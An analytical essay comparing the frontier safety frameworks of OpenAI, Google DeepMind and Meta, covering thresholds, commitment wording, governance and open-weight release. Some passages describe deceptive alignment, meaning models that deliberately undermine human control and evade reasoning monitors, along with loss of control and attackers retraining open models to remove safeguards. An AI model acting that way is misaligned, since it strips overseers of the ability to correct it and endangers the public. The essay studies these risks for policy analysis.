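OpenAI also relies on learning from deployment. Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI released its systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that people could discover their limits and work out how to make them safer. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. This is a good argument about harms that start small and leave time for correction. OpenAI concedes the argument's limits in a footnote to its 2025 framework, which says that new severe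 risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Releasing models gradually can teach the company about unforeseen problems that it can reverse, and its tracked categories cover some irreversible harms that it has foreseen. Neither offers much protection against irreversible harms that nobody has foreseen.

In the beta, OpenAI admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". Mowshowitz regrets the loss of this passage. The loss matters, but less than he suggests, since OpenAI never set risk levels for unknown dangers and would not have withheld a model because of them. It did give its Preparedness team a standing duty to look for them. In 2025 it promised only to review its categories periodically, or when it learned something significant.

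### Altman's two Senate testimonies

The beta appeared seven months after the hearing at which Altman asked for something stronger than a voluntary framework. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools needed licences, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Graham then described an agency that could take away a licence and put a company out of business, and Altman said, "Clearly that should be part of what an agency can do." OpenAI's later framework also tied requirements to a model's capabilities, but company leaders took the place of a licensing agency.

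Two years later, Altman sounded quite different. On 8 May 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published the new framework, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a government-run "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He said he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and preferred to let the industry work out standards that a government body could then adopt. When asked whether the country needed its standards agency, NIST, to support this work, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," while the other three witnesses said yes (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

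A licence is a form of prior approval, so the two positions conflict unless Altman still favoured a narrower licence for the most dangerous models, which he did not say in 2025. The difference is partly due to the questions he was asked. Graham invited him to endorse an agency, while Cruz was chairing a hearing about beating China and compared prior approval to European regulation. Most of the damage Altman then described would come from limits on data, chips and infrastructure, not from safety tests. Lima-Strong summarised him as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but his answer to Cruz was only about government approval. Even so, Fortune (2025) reasonably called the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023.

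When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman directly whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good," but added that experience had left him "more afraid that it could go too far". He was candid about changing his mind but offered no new evidence about the dangers of AI or the effects of licensing. The change also gave OpenAI's own rules a larger role. In 2023, the beta could be seen as a stopgap until Congress created an agency, but if industry is to write the standards and government to adopt them later, a company's framework becomes a draft of the law.

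OpenAI has since moved back towards binding rules. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework based on what state safety laws have in common. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI says society should decide how to manage the risks "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". In September, two months before Altman proposed shared limits on AI's abilities, OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

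### A second framework for the law

OpenAI wrote a separate document for the new Californian and European requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, rather than amending the Preparedness Framework. This lets OpenAI keep developing its own approach without tying that approach to legal definitions. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its work on the most serious risks, and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

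The legal framework covers more risks. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also added loss of control and harmful manipulation, and restored nuclear and radiological weapons alongside biological and chemical ones.

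OpenAI returned to manipulation about a year after it had dropped persuasion, most likely because European rules call for it. It describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It sets no levels of ability for manipulation, though it does for the other dangers. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to track the danger before it became a problem, which monitoring after release does not do.

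For biology and cyberattacks, OpenAI reused much of the wording of its High and Critical definitions in the upper two tiers of the legal document, so it wrote many of the standards it is now legally required to follow. The rules for changing those standards are stricter, however. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and its legal department oversees the process.

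OpenAI says that some of its practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond the law. This is true of what OpenAI promises to do about the worst dangers, since only the Preparedness Framework contains an explicit promise to halt development of a Critical model. It is no longer true of the range of dangers, because the separate document that OpenAI has designated as the framework California requires includes more of them and counts smaller disasters. That document mainly concerns models OpenAI has released, along with some internal uses. OpenAI's legal duty to comply with a published framework presumably applies to that document and not to the Preparedness Framework, so the promise to halt development still depends on OpenAI's word.

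## Google DeepMind presents its framework as exploratory research

Google DeepMind claimed less for its framework than Anthropic or OpenAI did for theirs. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company called its work "exploratory and based on preliminary research" and hoped it would contribute to a wider scientific conversation. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of existing models and that they expected the framework to "evolve significantly" as the company used it.

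There is a good case for this modesty. In 2024 no AI model was known to have caused a catastrophe, so the company had no accidents to learn from. It had to imagine how a disaster might happen, guess which abilities a model would need, and design tests for them, and any of these steps could go wrong. A company that turns such guesses into firm rules implies that it knows more than it does. If it publishes them as hypotheses, outsiders can look for mistakes while there is still time to correct them. Dragan and colleagues invited industry, academia and government to help refine the framework and agree on standards. They also warned that safeguards can slow innovation and limit access to useful tools, so a badly placed threshold does harm even if it is too cautious.

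Anthropic's experience supports this argument. Anthropic wrote firmer conditions in 2023 and admitted in 2026 that it often could not tell whether a model had met them.

### Thresholds as hypotheses

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). At a CCL, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. To define one, staff choose a field such as cyberattacks, trace the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and work out the smallest set of abilities it would need. Each CCL therefore rests on the hypothesis that a model without these abilities could not contribute much to that kind of harm.

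The first version had seven critical capability levels in four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It would reach one of the cybersecurity levels if it could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

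Google DeepMind runs its early warning tests only at intervals, so the warning threshold has to be low enough that a model just below it cannot reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Besides the tests tied to growth in effective compute, the company aimed in 2024 to test after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model.

Setting that margin requires forecasting how quickly the ability will grow. Two models may both fail a hacking task even though one is much closer to completing it, and a pass-or-fail score would hide that difference. Dragan and colleagues pointed to a paper by the company's Frontier Safety Team on ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. The paper also included predictions from expert forecasters. The framework depends on this research because an early warning is only useful if the forecast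 behind it is roughly right.

Google DeepMind also openly acknowledged gaps in its framework. It described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for released models, but had not yet decided which ones each CCL required. It called the technical options for the strictest safeguards "an open research problem". As a result, its if-then commitments described the conditions for action in much more detail than the actions the company would take.

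### From exploratory ideas to working rules

The company filled in much of the second half in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for every misuse CCL, including those for AI research. The recommendations ran from SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks to SL4 for the full automation of AI research. If a model reached a misuse CCL, the company would make it generally available only after an internal body had approved a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk was low enough. The company still said it was "not clear to what extent" its CCLs would translate into real-world harm.

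Version 2.0 also introduced two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. At the first level, a model would understand its situation well enough and be stealthy enough that the company could not rule out this behaviour without extra safeguards. An automated monitor would then check the model's written reasoning for signs of it. At the second level, the monitor would no longer be adequate, and the company listed the solution as future work. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) later called this approach exploratory in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

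By September 2025 Google was calling only parts of the framework "exploratory". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) described the framework in general as based on "early and evolving research". It used "exploratory" for a new CCL on harmful manipulation and for the levels in the misalignment section, previously called deceptive alignment. The misalignment levels were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and Google gave no criteria for deciding whether a risk at those levels was acceptable. Google had also become less sure of its proposed safeguard, an automated monitor, which it now called "one possible mitigation" after saying in February that it believed the monitor was "an effective mitigation".

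The same version made other parts of the framework firmer. Google extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Flynn and colleagues explained that such models would probably become part of AI development, where a misaligned model could do damage without being publicly released.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). These sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe", with a proportionate response. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition is almost the same as that of the first misalignment level, which was only an illustration in September 2025. When a model reaches this TCL, Google now promises to assess the risk periodically,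 including the risk from its own internal use, and to add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Google did not carry over the second misalignment level, which was for models that monitoring can no longer catch.

Google also raised the security it recommends for the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs to a standard it calls Security Level 2+. This is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The added measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Manipulation is now the only field whose threshold Google labels exploratory. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

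In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed the update's earlier thresholds and stronger security. But the reviewer found the stealth threshold vague, because Google does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer called this threshold arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google's wording does favour caution under uncertainty, since a model reaches the threshold when Google "cannot rule out" a serious loss of control. Without named tests, though, outsiders cannot check how Google ruled it out.

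One threshold has become less precise as the research has advanced. In 2024 Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of AI that dangerously accelerates research. In February 2025 it changed the example to AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and since September 2025 the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google may have found the speed of research as hard to measure as Anthropic did. Still, a research programme should make its hypotheses more precise over time, and this threshold is now harder to test than it was in 2024.

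### Can a company break an aim?

The main objection to the exploratory approach is that nobody can hold a company to an aim. Since February 2025, Google has said that it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so it would break no promise by staying silent. The security levels are recommendations, and Google may decide that other security is adequate. It adds that the recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole industry follows them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, it may respond by changing the threshold, which is normal in research but a strange way to enforce a rule.

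Google does make a commitment, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL goes to outside users only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. For low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the full assessment of the model's abilities but not this review. But Google also decides what counts as acceptable, so an outsider could show that Google had skipped the review, but would find it hard to show that Google had misapplied the standard. The GovAI reviewer found that the framework relies on internal judgement and does not specify when outside experts take part or what information they receive.

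The best reply is that companies tend to drop promises they make too early. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, critics accused it of a breach. Readers of Google's framework had less reason to feel misled, because the company told them from the start to expect changes.

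This reply is convincing for technical safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but much less so for procedures. Medical researchers decide before a drug trial which results would make them stop it, because they do not yet know whether the drug is safe. Google could likewise promise to inform a government about a dangerous model, or name the person who can block a release, without waiting for the science to mature.

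Google too has dropped something close to a promise. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other measures, if safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, and by September it had removed the passage. The framework still implies a hold, since Google accepts further development of a model at a CCL only if it considers the security adequate. Calling the framework exploratory did not prevent Google from weakening the commitment, and probably only made the change less conspicuous.

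The exploratory wording was easier to defend when the dangers were distant. Google DeepMind expected to have its first framework in place well before the risks appeared, but by August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in one of its models. The wording may also have legal effects now. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document, an approach the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed. If version 3.1 is the framework that California requires Google to follow, Google is legally bound to do what the framework says it "will" do, but not by statements that use "may" or "aim".

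Google DeepMind also sounds much more confident on its public frontier safety page than in the framework itself. On the page, it calls the framework "a rigorous, proactive system" and describes it as a set of protocols that "ensure" its models remain reliable and aligned with human values. In the 2025 framework, Google wrote that its process could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, but it removed the word "reliably" in 2026. The 2026 wording is easier to believe, but it does not support the public page's claim that the protocols "ensure" reliability and alignment.

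### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In August 2026 Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*). The Journal had reviewed the internal email announcing the move. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

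Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Google refused some requests to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. Fortune (2026) had already reported that Demis Hassabis, who has proposed a standards body for AI, would no longer be DeepMind's chief executive and that no one would replace him. Three engineers told Fortune that DeepMind was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google.

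Google's explanation is reasonable up to a point, since a central team can apply the same methods to many products. But the company gave nearly the opposite reason for an earlier move. In 2024, *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from another research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two moves may have involved different people, but the argument for being close to the models applies equally well to a team that tests them for weapons risks.

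Google may still be committed to the research despite the move. Research groups remain in DeepMind, and what staff fear has not necessarily happened. Leaving the laboratory could even protect testers from pressure to approve a launch. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because it represents Google to the governments that might regulate its models. A framework presented as research depends on testers having early access to the models and being free to report unwelcome findings, and staff were worried about both.

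Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the move changed who approves a release. In February 2025 Google DeepMind named three internal councils, including its own AGI Safety Council, that might review its response when a model reached an alert threshold. In version 3.1 Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

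## Meta presents its framework as compatible with open-weight release

Meta wrote its 2025 framework for models it planned to release with open weights. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, called weights, and anyone can then run the model on their own computers or train it further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally keep the weights of their most capable models private, so they can filter requests, ban users and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and it needed to show that a company could keep doing so while taking catastrophic risks seriously.

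### The case for giving models away

Meta first argues that advanced AI is expensive to build, and that a free model lets people without much money use it, compete with richer companies and make their own products. Meta's February 2025 announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, adds that open sourcing AI is "essential for cementing America's position" in technology, economic growth and national security. Meta presumably reasons that developers around the world will build on somebody's free models, and that the United States gains if those models are American.

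Meta also argues that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can test a published model and report what they find. This argument addresses a weakness in the other companies' frameworks. When a developer keeps its weights private, the public mostly has to trust the developer's account of its own tests. Researchers who have the weights can repeat those tests, or design harder ones, without asking permission. However, outsiders get the weights when everyone else does, so their findings come too late to keep the current model away from an attacker, though they can improve the next one.

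### How the 2025 test worked

Meta designed its framework around outcomes. Staff first listed catastrophes to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. They then wrote threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

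This approach suits open release better than a threshold based on capability alone. A model with graduate-level knowledge of chemistry could help a student or a poisoner, and a company that withheld every such model would release very little. Meta said it wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone".

Meta rated a model critical if it uniquely enabled a threat scenario, high if it gave significant help toward one, and moderate if it did neither. It could publish a moderate model, but would restrict a high one to a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. For models rated below critical, Meta would weigh benefits as well as risks.

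Suppose a criminal group wants software that can break into a well-defended company and steal its trade secrets without human help, a case that resembles Meta's first cyber scenario. Public tools can already find a way in and copy files out, but they all need an expert to get from the first computer to the rest of the network.

One new model makes it slightly easier for the group to find a way in. The group could already do that and still cannot get past the first computer, so Meta would rate the model moderate and could publish it. If the model made breaking in much easier, Meta might call the help significant and rate the model high. Another model can move through the whole network by itself. Because that is the step the group was missing, Meta would have to stop developing this model unless the company could mitigate the risk.

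Even then, Meta would look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and test the model again, and the model could drop to the high level. This is somewhat reasonable, because each scenario covers only part of the path to catastrophe. But it also allowed Meta to rewrite the test after a model had failed it.

### The baseline decides the result

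Now suppose another developer has already published a model that can move through the network. Meta's model is as capable as before, but it no longer uniquely enables the attack because the group could use the other model instead.

Meta also measures how much a new model helps by comparing it with what people can already use. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the new model with a control group who do not, and in 2025 Meta defined the control group as having "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of people complete a dangerous task with textbooks and the internet, 40% with an older open model, and 45% with Meta's new one. The new model adds 35 percentage points over textbooks and the internet but only 5 over the older model, and under Meta's definition the relevant figure is 5. Meta set no numerical threshold for significant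 help because it thought the science was too immature, and senior staff made the final assessment.

Like OpenAI's framework, Meta's covered only "net new" outcomes, so once an earlier model release had made an outcome achievable, Meta could argue that the framework no longer covered it.

Meta can reasonably argue that if attackers already have an equally good model, withholding its own protects almost nobody and denies the benefits to everyone else. But every developer can reason the same way. Five releases that each add 7 points would also take the success rate from 10% to 45%, and none of the five companies would have to consider its own contribution significant. Meta's own earlier releases also count as existing models.

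Meta's definition also did not distinguish open models from closed ones, whose owners can still refuse requests and ban users. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper of August 2025, handles closed models more carefully. Before releasing its open model, gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with open and closed models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold for biological risk. OpenAI could therefore use o3 to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was without assuming that attackers already had all of o3's capabilities.

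Meta corrected much of the baseline problem in April 2026. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta asks whether people could bring about an outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so earlier AI releases no longer remove a danger from the list. Its main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being "a material factor" in it. Several models can be material factors at once. However, Meta kept the old control group in its definition of uplift studies, so a model could still look harmless in a study that compares it with other AI.

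### Published weights cannot be recalled

The most obvious objection to open release is that it is permanent. Anthropic can repair a flaw in its filters the same day it finds one, but if Meta finds that it has misjudged a published model, it can stop offering the download but cannot delete the existing copies. Meta's 2025 list of possible safeguards included filters against misuse, checks against sanctions lists and blocks on users in certain countries, most of which Meta can apply only while it controls access. Meta named better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for future research, acknowledging that it did not yet have a good way to do it.

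Staged release, also on the list, partly addresses the problem. Meta can release a model to selected partners first and give outsiders time to prepare, which makes a mistake less likely but does not let Meta undo one.

Attackers can also remove the safeguards that Meta trains into a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names both problems in its headline. In 2025 Meta promised to consider the tools an attacker might add to a model. The 2026 framework is more specific. For an open release, Meta considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training, and itself trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

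Meta gives an example of a standard for models above the moderate level. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta may set higher figures where the risk is greater. But refusal rates provide little assurance once an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. An open model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous ability even after retraining, or if its safeguards survive the retraining.

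Another objection was that Meta's 2025 framework covered only scenarios in which people misused a model, for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. It considered deception by a model only as something that might make test results unreliable. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, focusing on whether developers could still evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Meta thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. But Meta cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's computer, so that monitoring depends on whoever downloads the model.

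### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg began to qualify Meta's position before the company changed its framework. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes it as a "clean break" from Llama, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models.

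Meta assessed Muse Spark under the new version of its framework, dated the day before the model's launch. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. It did not cover publishing the weights, and the framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires an updated report. In July Meta (2026) reported that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the high threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after finding that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

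Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. It trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, in this case the proprietary Muse Spark. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

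Meta released the model's weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but can run on two desktop computers. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) treated the release as a change of direction. The conditions of the release include a licence with limited commercial terms, which lets many developers use the model for free.

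Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta called that framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and did not explain in the announcement how it relates to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework from April, which it had used to assess the first Muse Spark models.

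More importantly, Meta's announcement does not explain how the model passed. Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk before safeguards, and version 1.2 was presumably at least as capable. Under the April rules, Meta would have needed evidence that an attacker could not restore the dangerous abilities by retraining the open version. The announcement gives no risk level or retraining results. Meta referred readers to a separate model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It also released the model with support for further training, including reinforcement learning, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes. Such tools are useful to ordinary developers, but an attacker would also need them to weaken the safeguards. Meta may well have tested for this, but it should have published the full evaluation with the weights, since nobody can withdraw the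 weights if the results are worrying.

Meta can still keep its most advanced models closed. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

Zuckerberg's fullest defence of openness is *The Future is for Everyone*, published on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. He argues that the greatest danger is a superintelligence controlled by a few people, companies or governments, or by AI itself. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were wrong, but he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people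 would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed that open-source AI is vital to preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything. Concentrated control is a real danger, and the other three companies' frameworks do little about it.

On cybersecurity, Zuckerberg points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because many people look for its flaws. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. Both points may be true in the long run, but until then a hospital with old software may take months to install a patch, while an attacker can use a new model at once. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need help in the near term, and proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions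 of new models, along with engineers to help fix weaknesses before release. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on biology. Two equally skilled lawyers can cancel each other out, but a person exposed to a new disease gains little from having the same model as the attacker. Zuckerberg recommends controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, which would help whether or not companies published their weights. He also observes that attackers have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy", but by then Meta could not recall the model that made them possible. Waiting for examples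 also contradicts Meta's framework, in which staff imagine catastrophes and test for them before they happen.

The national security case has changed little since 2025, except that rivals are closer to catching up. Zuckerberg writes that developers copy innovations within months and that even a month's delay to American releases could add significant risk. He wants American open models to be the best in the world and supports limits on exports of advanced chips. Publishing weights gives foreign developers something valuable for free, so the two policies are consistent only if a lack of chips holds those developers back more than a lack of models does.

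Under the April framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk approves a deployment. Zuckerberg also promised that the independent board would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. This would be a stronger check, although he acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", and a founder with that much control can usually replace the directors.

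### What changed when Meta closed some models

In February 2025 Meta wrote that open sourcing AI was "not optional", and that it intended to continue releasing models openly. Meta dropped that statement of intent from its April 2026 framework. It still listed the benefits of sharing weights, but only for cases where sharing was consistent with the framework's processes. It now opened the framework by promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which it can pursue through its own apps without releasing weights.

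The essay continues this shift. Zuckerberg calls open source a positive force and promises to "resume releasing some open source models", but his main commitment is to distribute AI widely, including through free services. Those services would give many people access to AI while leaving Meta in control of it. His argument about the balance of power supports open weights more strongly than free access to Meta's apps, because only people who have the weights can keep using a model after Meta stops offering it.

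Meta's reasons for keeping Muse Spark's weights private are less clear. Zuckerberg had warned about safety the year before, but Meta's April report does not show that the framework required the company to withhold them. Commercial motives probably played a part in the return to openness. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen behind those of its rivals, and that open models gave it a political argument for support. Meta now decides model by model whether to release the weights. Its framework sets conditions for open release but does not explain why Meta releases only some of the models that meet them.

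## How the stated purposes compare with what the texts promise

The four companies give different reasons for their frameworks, but the documents have similar parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what twelve companies' frameworks share, beginning with thresholds at which a model's ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The table below covers the texts of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Meta (April 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

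| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose** | Manage catastrophic risks and make the benefits of its models exceed their costs to the world | Prepare for abilities that create new risks of severe harm | Address severe risks while enabling innovation | Prepare for abilities that could lead to catastrophe while bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone |
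| **What triggers action** | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, plus a regular reporting date | A High or Critical rating in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or self-improvement | A tracked or critical level in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, or AI research and misalignment | A model that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or loss of control |
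| **Promised action** | Carry out its own plan for each threshold and publish Risk Reports; stricter steps are advice to the industry | High: security, and usually safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified safeguards | Review the remaining risk before release; apply the recommended security or judge other security adequate | High: release only after reducing the risk to moderate. Critical: continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
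| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| **Who checks** | A yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of some Risk Reports | A board committee; outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviewers; outside experts as needed | An internal governance team and the board; outside experts where appropriate |
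| **How the text changes** | The two officers propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The advisory group can recommend changes to leadership | Yearly review by corporate governance bodies | Yearly review; the two officers confirm changes and Meta publishes its reasons |

The companies' stated purposes differ most in how they treat benefits. OpenAI will not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic asks whether its models do more good than harm for the world as a whole, so it can release a model that poses a significant risk if it believes the benefits are greater. In version 3.0 of its policy, it promised to acknowledge such a risk openly.

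Google and Meta also weigh benefits. Google can accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Meta writes at length about the good its models could do, but its rule for high-risk models requires safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate before release, however useful the model is.

The companies make their firmest promises about different things. Anthropic's are mostly about what it will publish. Besides the regular Risk Reports, it promised in version 3.0 to explain within 30 days how a newly identified high-risk internal model changes its analysis. The other three companies' firmest promises are about the decision to release a model. Outsiders can easily see whether a report has appeared, but they can rarely tell whether a release decision was sound, so Anthropic's promises are probably the easiest to check, though they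 restrict its releases less.

### What "will", "may" and "aim" commit a company to

A company that says it "will" do something breaks its promise if it doesn't. If it says it "may" do something, it can act or not without breaking a promise. If it says it "aims" to do something, it has promised to try, and an outsider would usually need internal messages to prove that it didn't.

Anthropic also varies the strength of its commitments within a single row of its 2026 thresholds. For models that could help people make known weapons, it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It "expects" to meet the stricter standard it recommends to the industry, but "cannot make guarantees". A reader who remembers only the first phrase will overestimate what Anthropic has promised.

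A firm verb can also make a promise look stronger than it is, because the promise may depend on a loose test. Google will treat a model's remaining risk as acceptable if "we assess" that safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" has the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that OpenAI generally does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

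The same commentary includes the objection that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. This is true of OpenAI's main table, where a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. But elsewhere OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is rated High or Critical in any category and can carry out long tasks by itself. It lists this under "potential response", a weaker heading than the "safeguard guidelines" in the main table.

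Small qualifications affect what a framework promises as much as verbs do. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model past a critical threshold posed an acceptable risk "if, for example," it met certain conditions, so Google could have accepted a model on other grounds without departing from the text. In 2026 Google deleted "for example", which made the list firmer. But the text still uses "if" rather than "only if", so a reader has to infer that Google will refuse the risk when the conditions are not met.

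Meta's qualifications give the more dangerous models a weaker security promise. For a high-risk model, Meta promises stronger access controls and security protections to prevent theft or tampering. For a critical model, it promises stronger access controls to prevent theft or tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may have reasoned that no company can guarantee security against the attackers such a model would attract. That would explain "technically feasible", but "commercially practicable" lets cost limit the protection of the models that need it most.

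### What systematic readings found

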